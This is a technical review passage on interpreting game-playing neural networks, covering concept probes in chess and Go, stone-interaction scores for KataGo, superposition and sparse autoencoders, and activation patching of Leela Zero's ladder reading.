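*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports the most pessimistic findings. It studies a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without search, but does much worse at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. Memorised openings are useless in Chess960, but general principles still apply.

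The team chose six concepts: knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is secure), control of the centre, open files and diagonals, pawn play in the centre, pawn advances on the kingside, and pawn advances on the queenside. It took standard positions from an existing test collection and had strong players label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. It then probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network.

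Probe accuracy was between 70% and 85% in layers 2 to 5 and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Guessing would give 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move, develop "alien" representations. They also found that probes trained on standard chess did worse on Chess960, which they take as a sign that the network had memorised patterns without understanding the principles.

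The abstract gives the second result as a drop of 10–20%, but the drops in the detailed results are mostly smaller. Across three types of probe and six concepts, they range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and 14 of the 18 are below ten. Part of the drop could come from the probes. A probe fitted to standard positions may have learned to detect something that accompanies outposts in normal openings, even if the network represents outposts correctly.

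There is other evidence that the probes were a limiting factor. Two of the three types used only the activations at the end of the input sequence, 1,024 numbers for each layer. The third used the activations for the whole sequence, which include those 1,024, but consistently scored lower, so it must have made worse use of the information. Fitting a probe to Chess960 alone is even harder, with 40 examples per concept. The published results also don't include a probe on the raw board or on an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 85% in the early layers came from what the network had learned.

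The decline with depth is easier to believe, since AlphaZero's features for threats and material faded too. But most of AlphaZero's readable concepts levelled off without disappearing. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) traced Stockfish's concepts through the layers of another chess network. It found that preferences for most of them stayed fairly constant between layers 6 and 10, where playing strength also levelled off. Later layers also turn a judgement of the position into a move, and a separate number for an outpost may no longer be useful once it has contributed to that judgement. A falling score is consistent with this explanation, but also with the idea that the network has replaced the human concept with something stranger.

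### Checking what a probe leaves open

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers give it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which looks for concepts that people lack, describes studying a machine through human knowledge as a bias. One remedy is to break up the activations without labels. McGrath and colleagues did this by approximating each layer with 36 recurring patterns of activation. They recognised some of the patterns, including one in layer 3 that counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. These might be unfamiliar chess concepts, or the method might have divided the activations badly. For Go, *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) extracts patterns of stones from KataGo without human labels.

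A network may also carry information that it never uses. AlphaZero's early layers contain Stockfish's imbalance score in readable form, but the score has almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's value estimate. The tests in Hex address this through play, although a program could pass them by some other route. A more direct check is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether the output changes:

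z′ = z − (g(z) / ‖w‖²) w

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The change sets the probe's total to zero, so a yes-or-no probe no longer favours either answer. If removing "ladder" makes a Go network misplay ladders, and an equally large change in a random direction does not, the network was probably using the probe's direction. If the network still plays ladders correctly, researchers should fit a new probe before drawing conclusions, since the network may store the concept in more than one place. McGrath and colleagues warn that such changes can produce activations unlike any the network normally has, and the later layers may then give meaningless results. Comparing the results with those of the random change helps to detect this.

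Nor does a probe's accuracy show how much of the network's skill the concept explains. A probe might detect check perfectly, but most positions contain no check, so this would explain very little of how AlphaZero evaluates a game. The better measure is how closely all the human concepts together can predict the value estimate v. McGrath and colleagues used the formula

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

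in which each c is the score of one concept and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. Whatever the formula fails to predict could come from concepts that nobody has programmed, from combinations of familiar concepts that a weighted sum cannot express, or from features that people do not have. Even a small remainder could matter, because a difference of one percentage point in the chance of winning can change the move that a search selects. Researchers could measure its importance by letting the program search with this formula in place of its value network and counting how many more games it loses.

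## Extracting a Go network's own stone patterns

Researchers can work out which combinations of stones a network's estimate depends on by removing stones from the board and recording how the estimate changes. Unlike probing for human concepts, this method could reveal a pattern that no player has thought of. However, it describes only how the output depends on the stones, so a combination found this way may not correspond to any single feature inside the network.

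*Explaining AlphaGo* (2019) describes an early attempt to find such combinations. The researchers trained simpler networks to imitate a value network and used them to estimate how strongly each stone worked together with a new move. Go players then suggested reasons for the high estimates. They said, for example, that one black stone helped the new stone split White's stones into two groups. These reasons sound sensible, but the players gave them after seeing the estimates, and a strong player can probably find a reason for almost any stone.

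The most detailed study of this kind is *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, which Huilin Zhou and five colleagues published in 2023. They broke KataGo's value estimate into the effects of sets of stones and showed the results to professional players. They left out the policy network and the tree search.

### The joint effect of several stones

Zhou and colleagues first turn the network's estimate p, the probability that White wins, into an advantage score:

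v = log(p / (1 − p))

This is the logarithm of White's odds. An even game scores 0, a 75% chance for White scores about 1.1, and a 25% chance scores about −1.1. The interaction of a set of stones S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones in the two sets, and v(T) is the advantage score when the stones in T stay on the board and the other stones under study are removed. The sum adds v(T) if T lacks an even number of the stones in S, and subtracts it if T lacks an odd number.

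Suppose there are two stones, a and b. The score is 0 with neither of them on the board, 0.2 with only a, 0.1 with only b and 0.8 with both. The interaction is

0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.5

Together, the stones are worth 0.5 more than the sum of their separate effects. White's chance of winning is 50% with neither stone, 55% with a, 52.5% with b and 69% with both. If the score with both stones were 0.3, the interaction would be zero, and if it were lower, the interaction would be negative, as happens when two stones serve the same purpose.

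With three stones, the formula also subtracts the interactions of all the pairs, so it needs the scores of eight boards. Each further stone doubles the number of boards, because it can be present or absent. Ten stones need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boards, and 40 would need more than a trillion. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose five white and five black stones from each position and left all the others in place, so the "empty" board in their calculation still has those other stones on it.

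### AND and OR interactions

The interaction defined above is an AND interaction, because it affects the score only when all the stones in the set are present. Some relationships between stones are easier to describe with OR. Suppose a white group is caught in a ladder, and either of two distant white stones would let it escape. The score is 0 without them and 0.6 with one or both. Describing this with AND interactions takes three terms, 0.6 for each stone and −0.6 for the pair to cancel the double counting. A single OR interaction of 0.6, which applies when at least one of the stones is present, gives the same scores.

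The network's outputs do not determine how much of the score comes from AND interactions and how much from OR interactions. The ten stones give 1,024 scores, but there are 1,023 possible interactions of each type, so many different combinations of effects would produce the same scores. Zhou and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the division that minimises the total size of all the interactions, ignoring their signs. In the ladder example, the total is 1.8 with AND interactions and 0.6 with the OR interaction, so the result would be OR.

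The program may also change the score of each board by up to 0.38, to allow for random errors in the network's output. If these errors are independent and equally large on every board, an interaction of m stones has 2ᵐ times the variance of a single score, so a typical error of 0.05 per board becomes 0.1 for a pair of stones and 1.6 for a set of ten. A change of 0.38 is quite large, enough to move an even position to a 59% chance of a White win. Zhou and colleagues set this limit at one hundredth of the average strength of the strongest 1% of interactions before any adjustment. Those interactions must therefore have averaged about 38, although a score of even 10 would mean that White was practically certain to win. Adding and subtracting hundreds of scores can produce numbers far larger than any effect on the game.

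### What the method found in KataGo

In the first test, 80–85% of the interactions had a negligible effect. After Zhou and colleagues revised the method, more than 90% had only small effects across 50 positions from games KataGo played against itself. Explaining the score of a single position still took about 100 to 250 interactions, each more than 15% as strong as the strongest one. That was roughly 5–12% of all possible interactions.

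As a check, the researchers added up the interactions to reconstruct the network's score for each of the 1,024 boards, and the results matched the real scores well. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their formula adds up every interaction, including the small ones, and such a sum can reproduce any set of 1,024 scores, even random ones. Using only the 100 to 250 strong interactions would be a more informative test. Running the method on an untrained network would also show how much of the simplicity comes from KataGo and how much from the program's search for a simple description.

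Another difficulty was that many of the strong interactions involved a large number of stones. A set of three stones may occur in many games, but a particular set of eight is probably specific to one position. Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to the boards used in the calculation. Real games have about equal numbers of black and white stones, and so did nearly all of KataGo's training positions. The calculation removes the ten chosen stones in every possible combination, and only 252 of the 1,024 resulting boards have equal numbers of black and white among the chosen stones that remain. As the difference between the two numbers grows, each additional stone changes the network's average score less.

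This levelling off can create an interaction between unrelated stones. Suppose that two white stones on opposite sides of the board would each raise the score by 1.0, but the score cannot rise above 1.5. The formula gives 1.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 0 = −0.5, although neither stone affects what the other does. The paper's derivation uses a quadratic curve to explain why large sets have strong interactions, but this explanation is incomplete because a quadratic curve creates interactions only between pairs of stones. A curve that bends more sharply can create interactions in larger sets too.

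Zhou and colleagues subtracted a correction from each board's score, starting from the average score of boards with the same difference between the numbers of black and white stones. They also penalised interactions among six to ten stones to favour simpler ones. After these changes, interactions among large sets of stones became much weaker. This makes the results easier to read, but the penalty directly favours this outcome, so the weakening does not show that KataGo itself relies on small patterns.

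### Scoring 50 combinations

Even 100 interactions are too many to teach, so the researchers looked for combinations of stones that recurred in several of them. For example, stones 1, 3 and 8 might have an interaction of their own and also be part of {1, 3, 8, 9} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 8}. With guidance from professional players, Zhou and colleagues marked 50 combinations by hand. They gave each combination T the score

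φ(T) = Σ (|T| / |S|) · [I_and(S) + I_or(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that contains all the stones in T. A positive score favours White, and a negative one favours Black. Suppose that {1, 3, 8} has an interaction of 0.6, {1, 3, 8, 9} has one of −0.8 and {1, 3, 4, 5, 8} has one of 0.5. The combination {1, 3, 8} receives all of the first, three quarters of the second and three fifths of the third, so its score is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.3. A score near zero can therefore hide strong effects in opposite directions.

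The score also leaves out what each stone contributes separately, so it is not the amount White would lose if the stones were removed. In the earlier two-stone example, removing both stones lowers White's advantage by 0.8, but the pair's score is 0.5.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) explain this difference in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* by comparing φ with the Shapley value, a standard measure of how much each input contributes to an output. The Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its members. Stone a gets its own 0.2 plus half of the 0.5, for 0.45, and stone b gets 0.35, which makes 0.8 in total. Zheng and colleagues prove that the difference between a combination's score and the total for its individual stones always comes from interactions that include some but not all of its stones.

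### Cases that players recognised

Zhou and colleagues report that many scores agreed with the players' understanding and a few did not, but they don't give a count. In one position, {1, 5, 8} scored higher than {1, 2, 8}, which suggests that white stone 5 was worth more than white stone 2. The players agreed, saying that stone 5 protected four other white stones, while stone 2 did much less.

In two other positions, the scores matched the players' judgement that a stone was inefficient. In the first, {1, 3, 8} and {2, 3, 8} each scored higher than {1, 2, 3, 8}, and the players considered stone 2 a wasted move once stones 1, 3 and 8 were in place. In the second, adding a white stone to either of two combinations lowered the score, and the players thought this stone contributed little alongside its neighbours. If these interpretations are correct, the method found examples of bad shape.

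But an added stone can be good even if the larger combination has a lower score. Suppose stone a adds 0.2 to White's advantage and stone b adds 0.1, with no interaction between them. Then a alone scores 0.2 and {a, b} scores zero, because φ counts only interactions that include both stones. By this comparison, b would look like a wasted move even though it helps White. The researchers could check the players' verdict more directly by removing only the supposedly wasted stone and seeing whether White's advantage falls.

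### Cases that puzzled them

In one position, the stone combination {6, 7, 8} scored 1.00, in White's favour, and {3, 6, 7} scored −1.15, in Black's favour. The players could not see why replacing stone 8 with stone 3 should reverse the advantage. In another position, {1, 2, 3, 4} scored 1.34 and {1, 2, 3, 9} scored −1.71.

Such opposite scores are consistent. Any interaction that includes stones 3, 6, 7 and 8 adds the same amount to both three-stone scores, so the difference of 2.15 comes from interactions that include stones 6 and 7 and only one of stones 3 and 8. Each combination has 128 possible interactions of this kind, counting AND and OR separately. A player who sees only the three marked stones does not know which of these interactions produced the score, or which other stones they involve. Showing the strongest interactions might make some puzzling scores easier to understand.

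The paper's appendix gives further examples. In one position, the players thought that two black stones were caught and White was ahead, but they could not make sense of the scores for two combinations that each included one of these stones. In another position, {1, 2, 9} scored lower than {1, 2, 3, 9}. Zhou and colleagues took this to mean that black stone 3 was a poor move, since adding it raised White's score, but the players thought it was valuable. This comparison has the same problem as the ones the players agreed with, so they may well have been right about the stone.

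According to a footnote, the Go players also co-authored the paper. They had helped choose the combinations and knew the study's aim. Their comments help in interpreting the positions, but they are not an independent test of whether the network has learned something that professionals don't know.

### The later test with five players

Zheng and colleagues, including one researcher from the 2023 study, repeated the exercise with some changes. They had KataGo play 40 moves against itself, and professional players again picked five white and five black stones. This time, players marked combinations that formed familiar shapes, and the researchers separately took the combinations with the strongest interactions. The second method is better suited to finding unfamiliar patterns because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a pattern first.

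The team also hired five expert players to compare the results with human intuition on many more boards. Under the players' guidance, it excluded combinations of more than six stones, which often had a negligible effect and probably reflected noise. Some of the remaining combinations did not match the experts' expectations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people usually judge a pattern by reading a few moves ahead, whereas the value network has learned long-term regularities from far more games than a person could play. According to the paper, the experts said they had learned something new.

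The explanation is plausible, but players also use long-range ideas such as influence, and the study does not test the explanation against the simpler possibility that some scores are misleading. If the puzzling combinations reflect long-term regularities, they should predict the results of new games. The experts said they had learned something, but that does not show the regularities are real, because people can also learn a false pattern and feel they understand it.

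Zheng and colleagues tested the method on networks for which they knew the right answer. They note that this is difficult with an ordinary network, which may not have learned what it should have. So they trained networks to reproduce 20 invented formulas, each a sum of known interactions, and measured on a scale from 0 to 1 how far a group of inputs acted as a unit. Groups that always acted together scored 0.948 on average, those that sometimes acted together scored 0.590, and those that never did scored 0.013.

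The calculation can therefore recover real interactions. But in the invented formulas, every combination of present and absent inputs had a correct value that the network could learn, and this may not be true of a Go board with seven stones removed.

### How a puzzling score could be an artefact

Chess researchers use similar methods. *PAWN* (2026) defines a piece's value as the engine's evaluation of the position minus the evaluation with that piece removed. It excludes kings and skips any removal that would leave an illegal position. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) uses the Shapley value. It acknowledges that removing pieces is not legal in chess, but notes that analysts have long imagined positions without a certain piece.

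Removing stones from a Go board always leaves a legal position, since it only creates empty points and so never leaves a group without liberties. But many of these positions would hardly ever occur between competent players. A wall may have a hole in the middle, or one side may have several extra stones. KataGo may evaluate such boards poorly, as it did with rings. An error on a board with missing stones would carry the same weight in the interaction formula as the network's evaluation of the real position.

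The choice of stones also matters. Suppose that stones a and b have a joint effect of 0.5 only when a third stone, c, is present. If c is among the ten stones, the method assigns the 0.5 to {a, b, c}. If c is part of the fixed background, the method assigns it to {a, b}. An expert who sees only the pair highlighted may be puzzled because the pattern has three stones.

The division into AND and OR interactions can reverse the sign of φ. In the ladder example, φ for the two helping stones is −0.6 if the program uses only AND interactions and 0.6 if it uses the OR interaction. Both descriptions reproduce the network's scores exactly. The program selects the second here because its total is smaller, but with ten stones, noise and an added penalty on large sets, the choice will often be less clear. A puzzling score might change sign if the researchers chose a different penalty.

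Dividing an interaction equally among its stones is also a convention. *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) examines the assumptions behind the Shapley value when inputs interact negatively. This is relevant to Go, where two stones often do the same job.

The puzzling patterns may still be real. KataGo might well rely on combinations that professionals have missed, and some of the scores might point to them. But the players' confusion is not evidence for this, because a mistake in the method would confuse them just as much.

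### How to test whether a pattern is real and useful

Researchers could first check whether the score stays similar under reasonable changes to the method. They could repeat the calculation with different background stones and penalties, and then with other Go networks trained separately. If {6, 7, 8} scored close to 1.00 each time, the result would probably not be an artefact of one set of choices. It could still be an error that the networks share, as with the rings.

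The next step is to test the pattern in real positions. The researchers would write down in advance where the stones must stand, what must surround them and how much they should help White. They could then search new game records for matching positions, and pair each with a similar position in which one of the stones stands on a neighbouring point. Both positions would come from real games and have the same number of stones, so the researchers would not need to remove any. If the description is right, the network's estimates for the two positions should differ by about the predicted amount.

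Strong programs could then play the positions out, with some games against attackers trained to exploit mistakes. If the ordinary positions are even and the pattern adds 0.3 to White's advantage score, White should win about 57% of the games with the pattern and 50% of those without it. It would take roughly 360 games of each kind for this difference to reach two standard errors.

Experts may be able to explain any pattern they are shown, so a test of whether they recognise a real one needs a control. Researchers could show professional players a mix of genuine scores and scores with the sign reversed, and ask them to identify the genuine ones and explain every score. If the players explained the reversed scores just as convincingly, their explanations would not be evidence that the pattern made sense.

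A test like the one suggested for Fan Hui's explanation of move 37 would show whether the pattern is useful. If it is, players who have studied its description should choose better moves in new positions than equally strong players who have spent the same time on ordinary Go problems. The moves would be judged by the results of games played from those positions.

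## Why a feature without a name is hard to inspect

Anyone can download Leela Zero, read all 47 million weights and record every activation it produces for a position. But *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) points out that people do not consider access to a network's exact computation enough to understand it. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* avoids this problem because its stone combinations describe only how KataGo's output depends on the board. To identify a pattern in the activations themselves, researchers have to find the feature, describe it and check the description. A probe cannot find an unknown pattern, because nobody can label boards for that pattern.

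### Single activations need not mean anything

The search would be simple if every activation in a layer stood for one feature, but in some networks there is no reason why it should. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, 3 and 1, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by weights of 2 and 1 and adds the results, which gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Rotating both the activations (3, 1) and the weights (2, 1) by 45 degrees turns them into about (1.41, 2.83) and (0.71, 2.12). The unit now computes 0.71 × 1.41 + 2.12 × 2.83, which is still 7.

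This works for vectors of any length. If a is the layer's vector, W the next layer's weights, R a rotation and Rᵀ the reverse rotation, then

(WRᵀ)(Ra) = Wa

The output and the sum of the squared weights are the same for every possible rotation, so even a penalty on large weights, like the one in AlphaGo Zero's loss, would not make training favour one version. If the first number stood for "this group has an eye" before the rotation, it would stand for a mixture of two things afterwards.

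The argument holds only if the network reads the vector through weighted sums alone. Transformers come close, because their layers mostly read and update a shared vector this way. In a convolutional Go network, each unit also replaces a negative total with zero, which treats every number separately. This turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). It leaves the rotated version, (2.83, 1.41), unchanged because neither number is negative, so the two networks no longer compute the same thing.

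Researchers have some reason to look at individual channels in Leela Zero. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for each intersection on the board. Some channels keep a recognisable role through much of the network. A few record where each player's stones are, and one looks very much like the final move probabilities.

### More features than dimensions

A layer may also have to store more features than it has units. Suppose it has two units and three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between them:

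A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two directions is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For A and B it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other pairs have the same overlap. The next layer reads a feature by calculating the overlap between the activations and that feature's direction.

If only A is active, the layer contains (1, 0), and the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero gives the right answer. If A and B are both active, the layer contains (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read 0.5, half their true strength. If all three are active, they cancel out to (0, 0), so the next layer receives the same input as it would if none of them were active.

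In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works well when few features are active at once, and larger layers have much more room for it. In 256 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in magnitude, so a layer could store far more than 256 features with little interference. A rare Go pattern would be a good candidate for superposition because it would seldom be active at the same time as the features it overlaps with.

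With superposition, a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. In the example, the first unit is 1 when A is active and −0.5 when either B or C is active. Superposition would explain why single units are often hard to interpret, but it is still a hypothesis about real networks, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as one.

### Rewriting the activations as a few active entries

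The usual tool for separating overlapping features is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's vector x as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on from a large dictionary:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each f is the strength of one dictionary entry and is never negative, and b is a constant vector. Researchers train the autoencoder on a large number of recorded activations. A common version of its loss is

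‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises differences between the original vector and the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers don't have to name any concepts in advance. Afterwards, they look at the inputs that activate each entry and try to work out what it stands for.

The penalty can also produce entries that the network does not compute as separate features. In the example above, the vector (0.5, 0.87) appears when A and B are both active. A dictionary containing only A, B and C needs two entries to describe this vector, with a total strength of 2. If the dictionary also has an entry pointing in the direction (0.5, 0.87), that entry alone can describe the vector with a strength of 1. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has a lower loss.

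*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because it then needs only one active entry per object instead of two. In Go, a dictionary might contain "ladder with a helping stone" even if the network represents the ladder and the stone separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only tries to reconstruct the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

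Leask and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size by training eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They then added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some entries reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others increased it because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already had. The team also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and it split an entry for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and entries in the large ones could often be divided further. The researchers recommend choosing whichever size suits the task.

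Even dictionaries of the same size differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each entry in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other and counted the entry as shared if the two directions were similar enough. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of the entries were shared, compared with 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

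The unshared entries were harder to interpret on average, but many made good sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose also found that older autoencoders, trained with a penalty like the one above, agreed more than newer ones that keep a fixed number of entries active. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% agreement with small dictionaries.

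If a pattern that no professional recognised appeared in one dictionary of KataGo's features but not in another, it could still be real. But the number of features without a human name would depend on the dictionary's size, the training method and the random starting weights. It is better to start with patterns that reappear across many runs.

### Finding words for it

Researchers usually inspect a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly. This can be unhelpful when the inputs are board positions. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows 64 positions that strongly activate one feature of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. It warns that patterns are difficult to see in such a collection and that people can easily be misled. The paper therefore calculates averages over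 the 2,048 most strongly activating positions out of 1.2 million, such as how often each square contained the current player's pieces.

Averaging positions works best when the pattern always appears in the same place. A Go pattern can occur anywhere on the board, in eight orientations, so the average would blur into an even grey unless the researchers first lined the positions up. They would already need some idea of what the pattern is to do that.

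Hewitt and colleagues think that existing words will often be inadequate. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept that seems shared may differ on closer inspection. They propose inventing new words for machine concepts. A good word would be general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative. In Go, a word for one exact arrangement of 50 stones would almost never apply, while "good position" would explain very little.

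Using a new word also helps researchers remember that they may not have found the concept they expected. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Its discoverers called it the "sentiment neuron", which makes it easy to assume that the unit always matches the human idea of sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues use AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of a concept without a name. They conjecture that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern that people had not thought of, but Fan Hui explained at least part of the move in ordinary Go terms.

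Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words because short words are easier to combine, though they concede that a longer description in existing words may be possible for any concept. For example, the Go term "ladder breaker", for a stone that helps the defender escape a ladder, is convenient because players already have the word "ladder".

After someone invents a word for a concept, people still have to learn what it means. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the concept must be close enough to what the learner already knows. They tested the idea by giving a language model new words and adjusting only the vectors for those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers and another their variety. Both taught the model a human concept, whereas a Go player would need to learn a concept from the machine. A third word, for the model's own standard of a good answer,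 is closer to the Go player's case.

### What a language model can put into words

People can ask a language model what it is doing, but they can't ask a Go network. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which internal representations its Claude models can put into words. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that token, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts to find directions that work in many contexts.

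At any moment, only about 25 of these word directions were meaningfully active, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Yet they strongly affected what the model reported. In one test, the researchers told a model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal representation of each item into the small part that lay along the word directions and the much larger remainder. When they swapped the small part for that of another item, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

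Another experiment used text with line breaks at a regular width. The model continued the text and broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But none of the word directions for numbers were active, and changing them did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, directions for numbers did become active, and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65.

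A model can use a quantity without holding it in a form it can readily report. But the researchers easily named this one, the number of characters in a line, so the 10% is a poor guide to how many of a network's features people could describe. The method also misses concepts that need more than one vocabulary entry, and much of what it leaves out seems to be low-level tracking of grammar.

The Anthropic researchers suggest that words may have this special role because a language model can act only by producing them. If so, there is little reason to expect comparable word directions in a Go network, which produces moves and an estimate of the winner. People would then have to supply any description of its features in words.

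### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Checking a description takes a lot of work even when the concept is exact and every player knows it. In a study published in 2023, researchers examined how Leela Zero recognises that a helping stone will rescue a group from a ladder. They chose Leela Zero because KataGo's input already marks ladders, which would have made the question much less interesting.

They made 50 pairs of boards, each with one board that had a helping stone in the ladder's path and one that did not. The policy network gave the move that continues the chase a typical probability of 39.7% without the stone and 3.4% with it. The researchers then ran the network on the boards without the stone, but replaced some of the activations with those from the matching boards that had it. This method is called activation patching. If the replaced activations carry the relevant information, the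 network should behave as if the stone were there. The researchers measured the effect as

effect = (log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

where each p is the probability of continuing the chase. An effect of 0 means that the replacement made no difference, and 100% means that it had the same effect as the stone.

Replacing channel 118 in the first five blocks of layers had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of only 15.7%. The replacement changed 1,805 of the more than 460,000 activations in those blocks, one for each intersection in each block. A probe might have shown that channel 118 contains information about the helping stone, but the replacement also shows that the network uses it.

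The network's judgement of the ladder forms very early, apparently about as soon as information from the helping stone can reach the move in question. Information can travel at most two points in each direction per block, so in one of the positions this took at least four blocks.

Channel 118 apparently responds to a stone in a place where it could break a ladder, whether or not there is a ladder. When the researchers moved a black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the move probabilities changed completely, but the channel stayed almost the same. The natural name "ladder detector" would therefore be wrong. Some other part of the network has to recognise the ladder itself, and the study did not explain how.

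The researchers also tried to find out how channel 118 gets its information. They identified 154 combinations of block and channel that contributed, but these reproduced only 31.5% of the full effect on the move. In the later blocks, the influence spread so widely that they decided a complete map would take too much computing power and not be very informative. Their results are for ladders in one of the four diagonal directions, though the others appear to have similar channels. They used only two starting lengths because Leela Zero performed much worse on shorter and longer ladders.

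Another part of the study examined where Leela Zero stores the value of passing, a move that does not belong to any point on the board. From the network's weights, the researchers found that it keeps most of this information along the top edge of the grid, but that the third row from the bottom also has some influence. They therefore predicted that strong moves in that row would make the network more likely to pass. They tested four rotated or reflected versions of the same position, which should be equivalent in Go. As predicted, the network was two to three times as likely to pass in the version with the best moves in that row as in the others. A player would have had no reason to expect this from the rules of Go.

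### Liberties as a player counts them

Liberties, like ladders, have an exact definition, so they seem an obvious next subject. However, an expert player who commented on the ladder study expected the network to track something fuzzier, closer to what players sometimes call fighting liberties, which is roughly the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group.

Suppose a group has two literal liberties, one of which is an eye. If the opponent must connect a stone before safely filling the other, capturing the group takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties. The count can also differ between fights, because a liberty that helps against one enemy group may be useless against another. If a ko is involved, a whole-number count can be misleading.

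If the player is right, a probe for literal liberties would give fairly good results even though the network computes something else. Where the network's judgement differed from the literal count, researchers might mistake a more useful judgement for noise. But the network's judgement may also be unreliable. Leela Zero sometimes fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left, and the player took this as a sign that it uses many overlapping shortcuts rather than a general method of counting.

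The player recommended starting with eyes, since there is rarely any need to count beyond two. Studying eyes might also help explain why KataGo loses rings of stones. One suspected cause is that it counts the same liberties repeatedly. Counting the same partial eye several times would have a clearer effect, because the network would then treat the group as alive whatever surrounds it, while a group with many liberties can still die. Wang and colleagues have compared KataGo's activations layer by layer on boards with a complete ring and a broken one. Making the same comparison for channels that respond to eyes would be one way to test whether KataGo overcounts eyes.

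### How much the successful explanations cover

Many researchers are more optimistic about interpreting networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) summarises their common working assumptions: networks store features in their activations, successive layers combine these features in structured circuits, and people can at least partly describe the resulting procedures. Recent work on chess networks gives this view considerable support.

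*Chessformer* (2026) reports that features extracted from the chess model MAIA-3 are highly interpretable and cover a wide range of chess concepts. The extraction produced 8,192 features. The researchers annotated the first 20 in each layer, which was a roughly unbiased sample because the order is arbitrary.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used two kinds of sparse dictionary to approximate the calculations in each layer of Leela Chess Zero, the chess counterpart of Leela Zero. Three chess players then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistent the inputs that activated each feature were. Features from the two kinds of dictionary averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own units. This supports the idea that the units mix several features and that dictionaries can separate many of them.

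Lin and colleagues also traced how features combine to produce a move. In one position, White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network, playing without search, gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and another move 35.8%. The researchers changed features and recorded how the move probabilities responded. They could explain the result in terms players already use: the network had taken account of the bishop supporting the queen, but some features gave too much weight to White's own defence, which lowered the probability of the checkmate.

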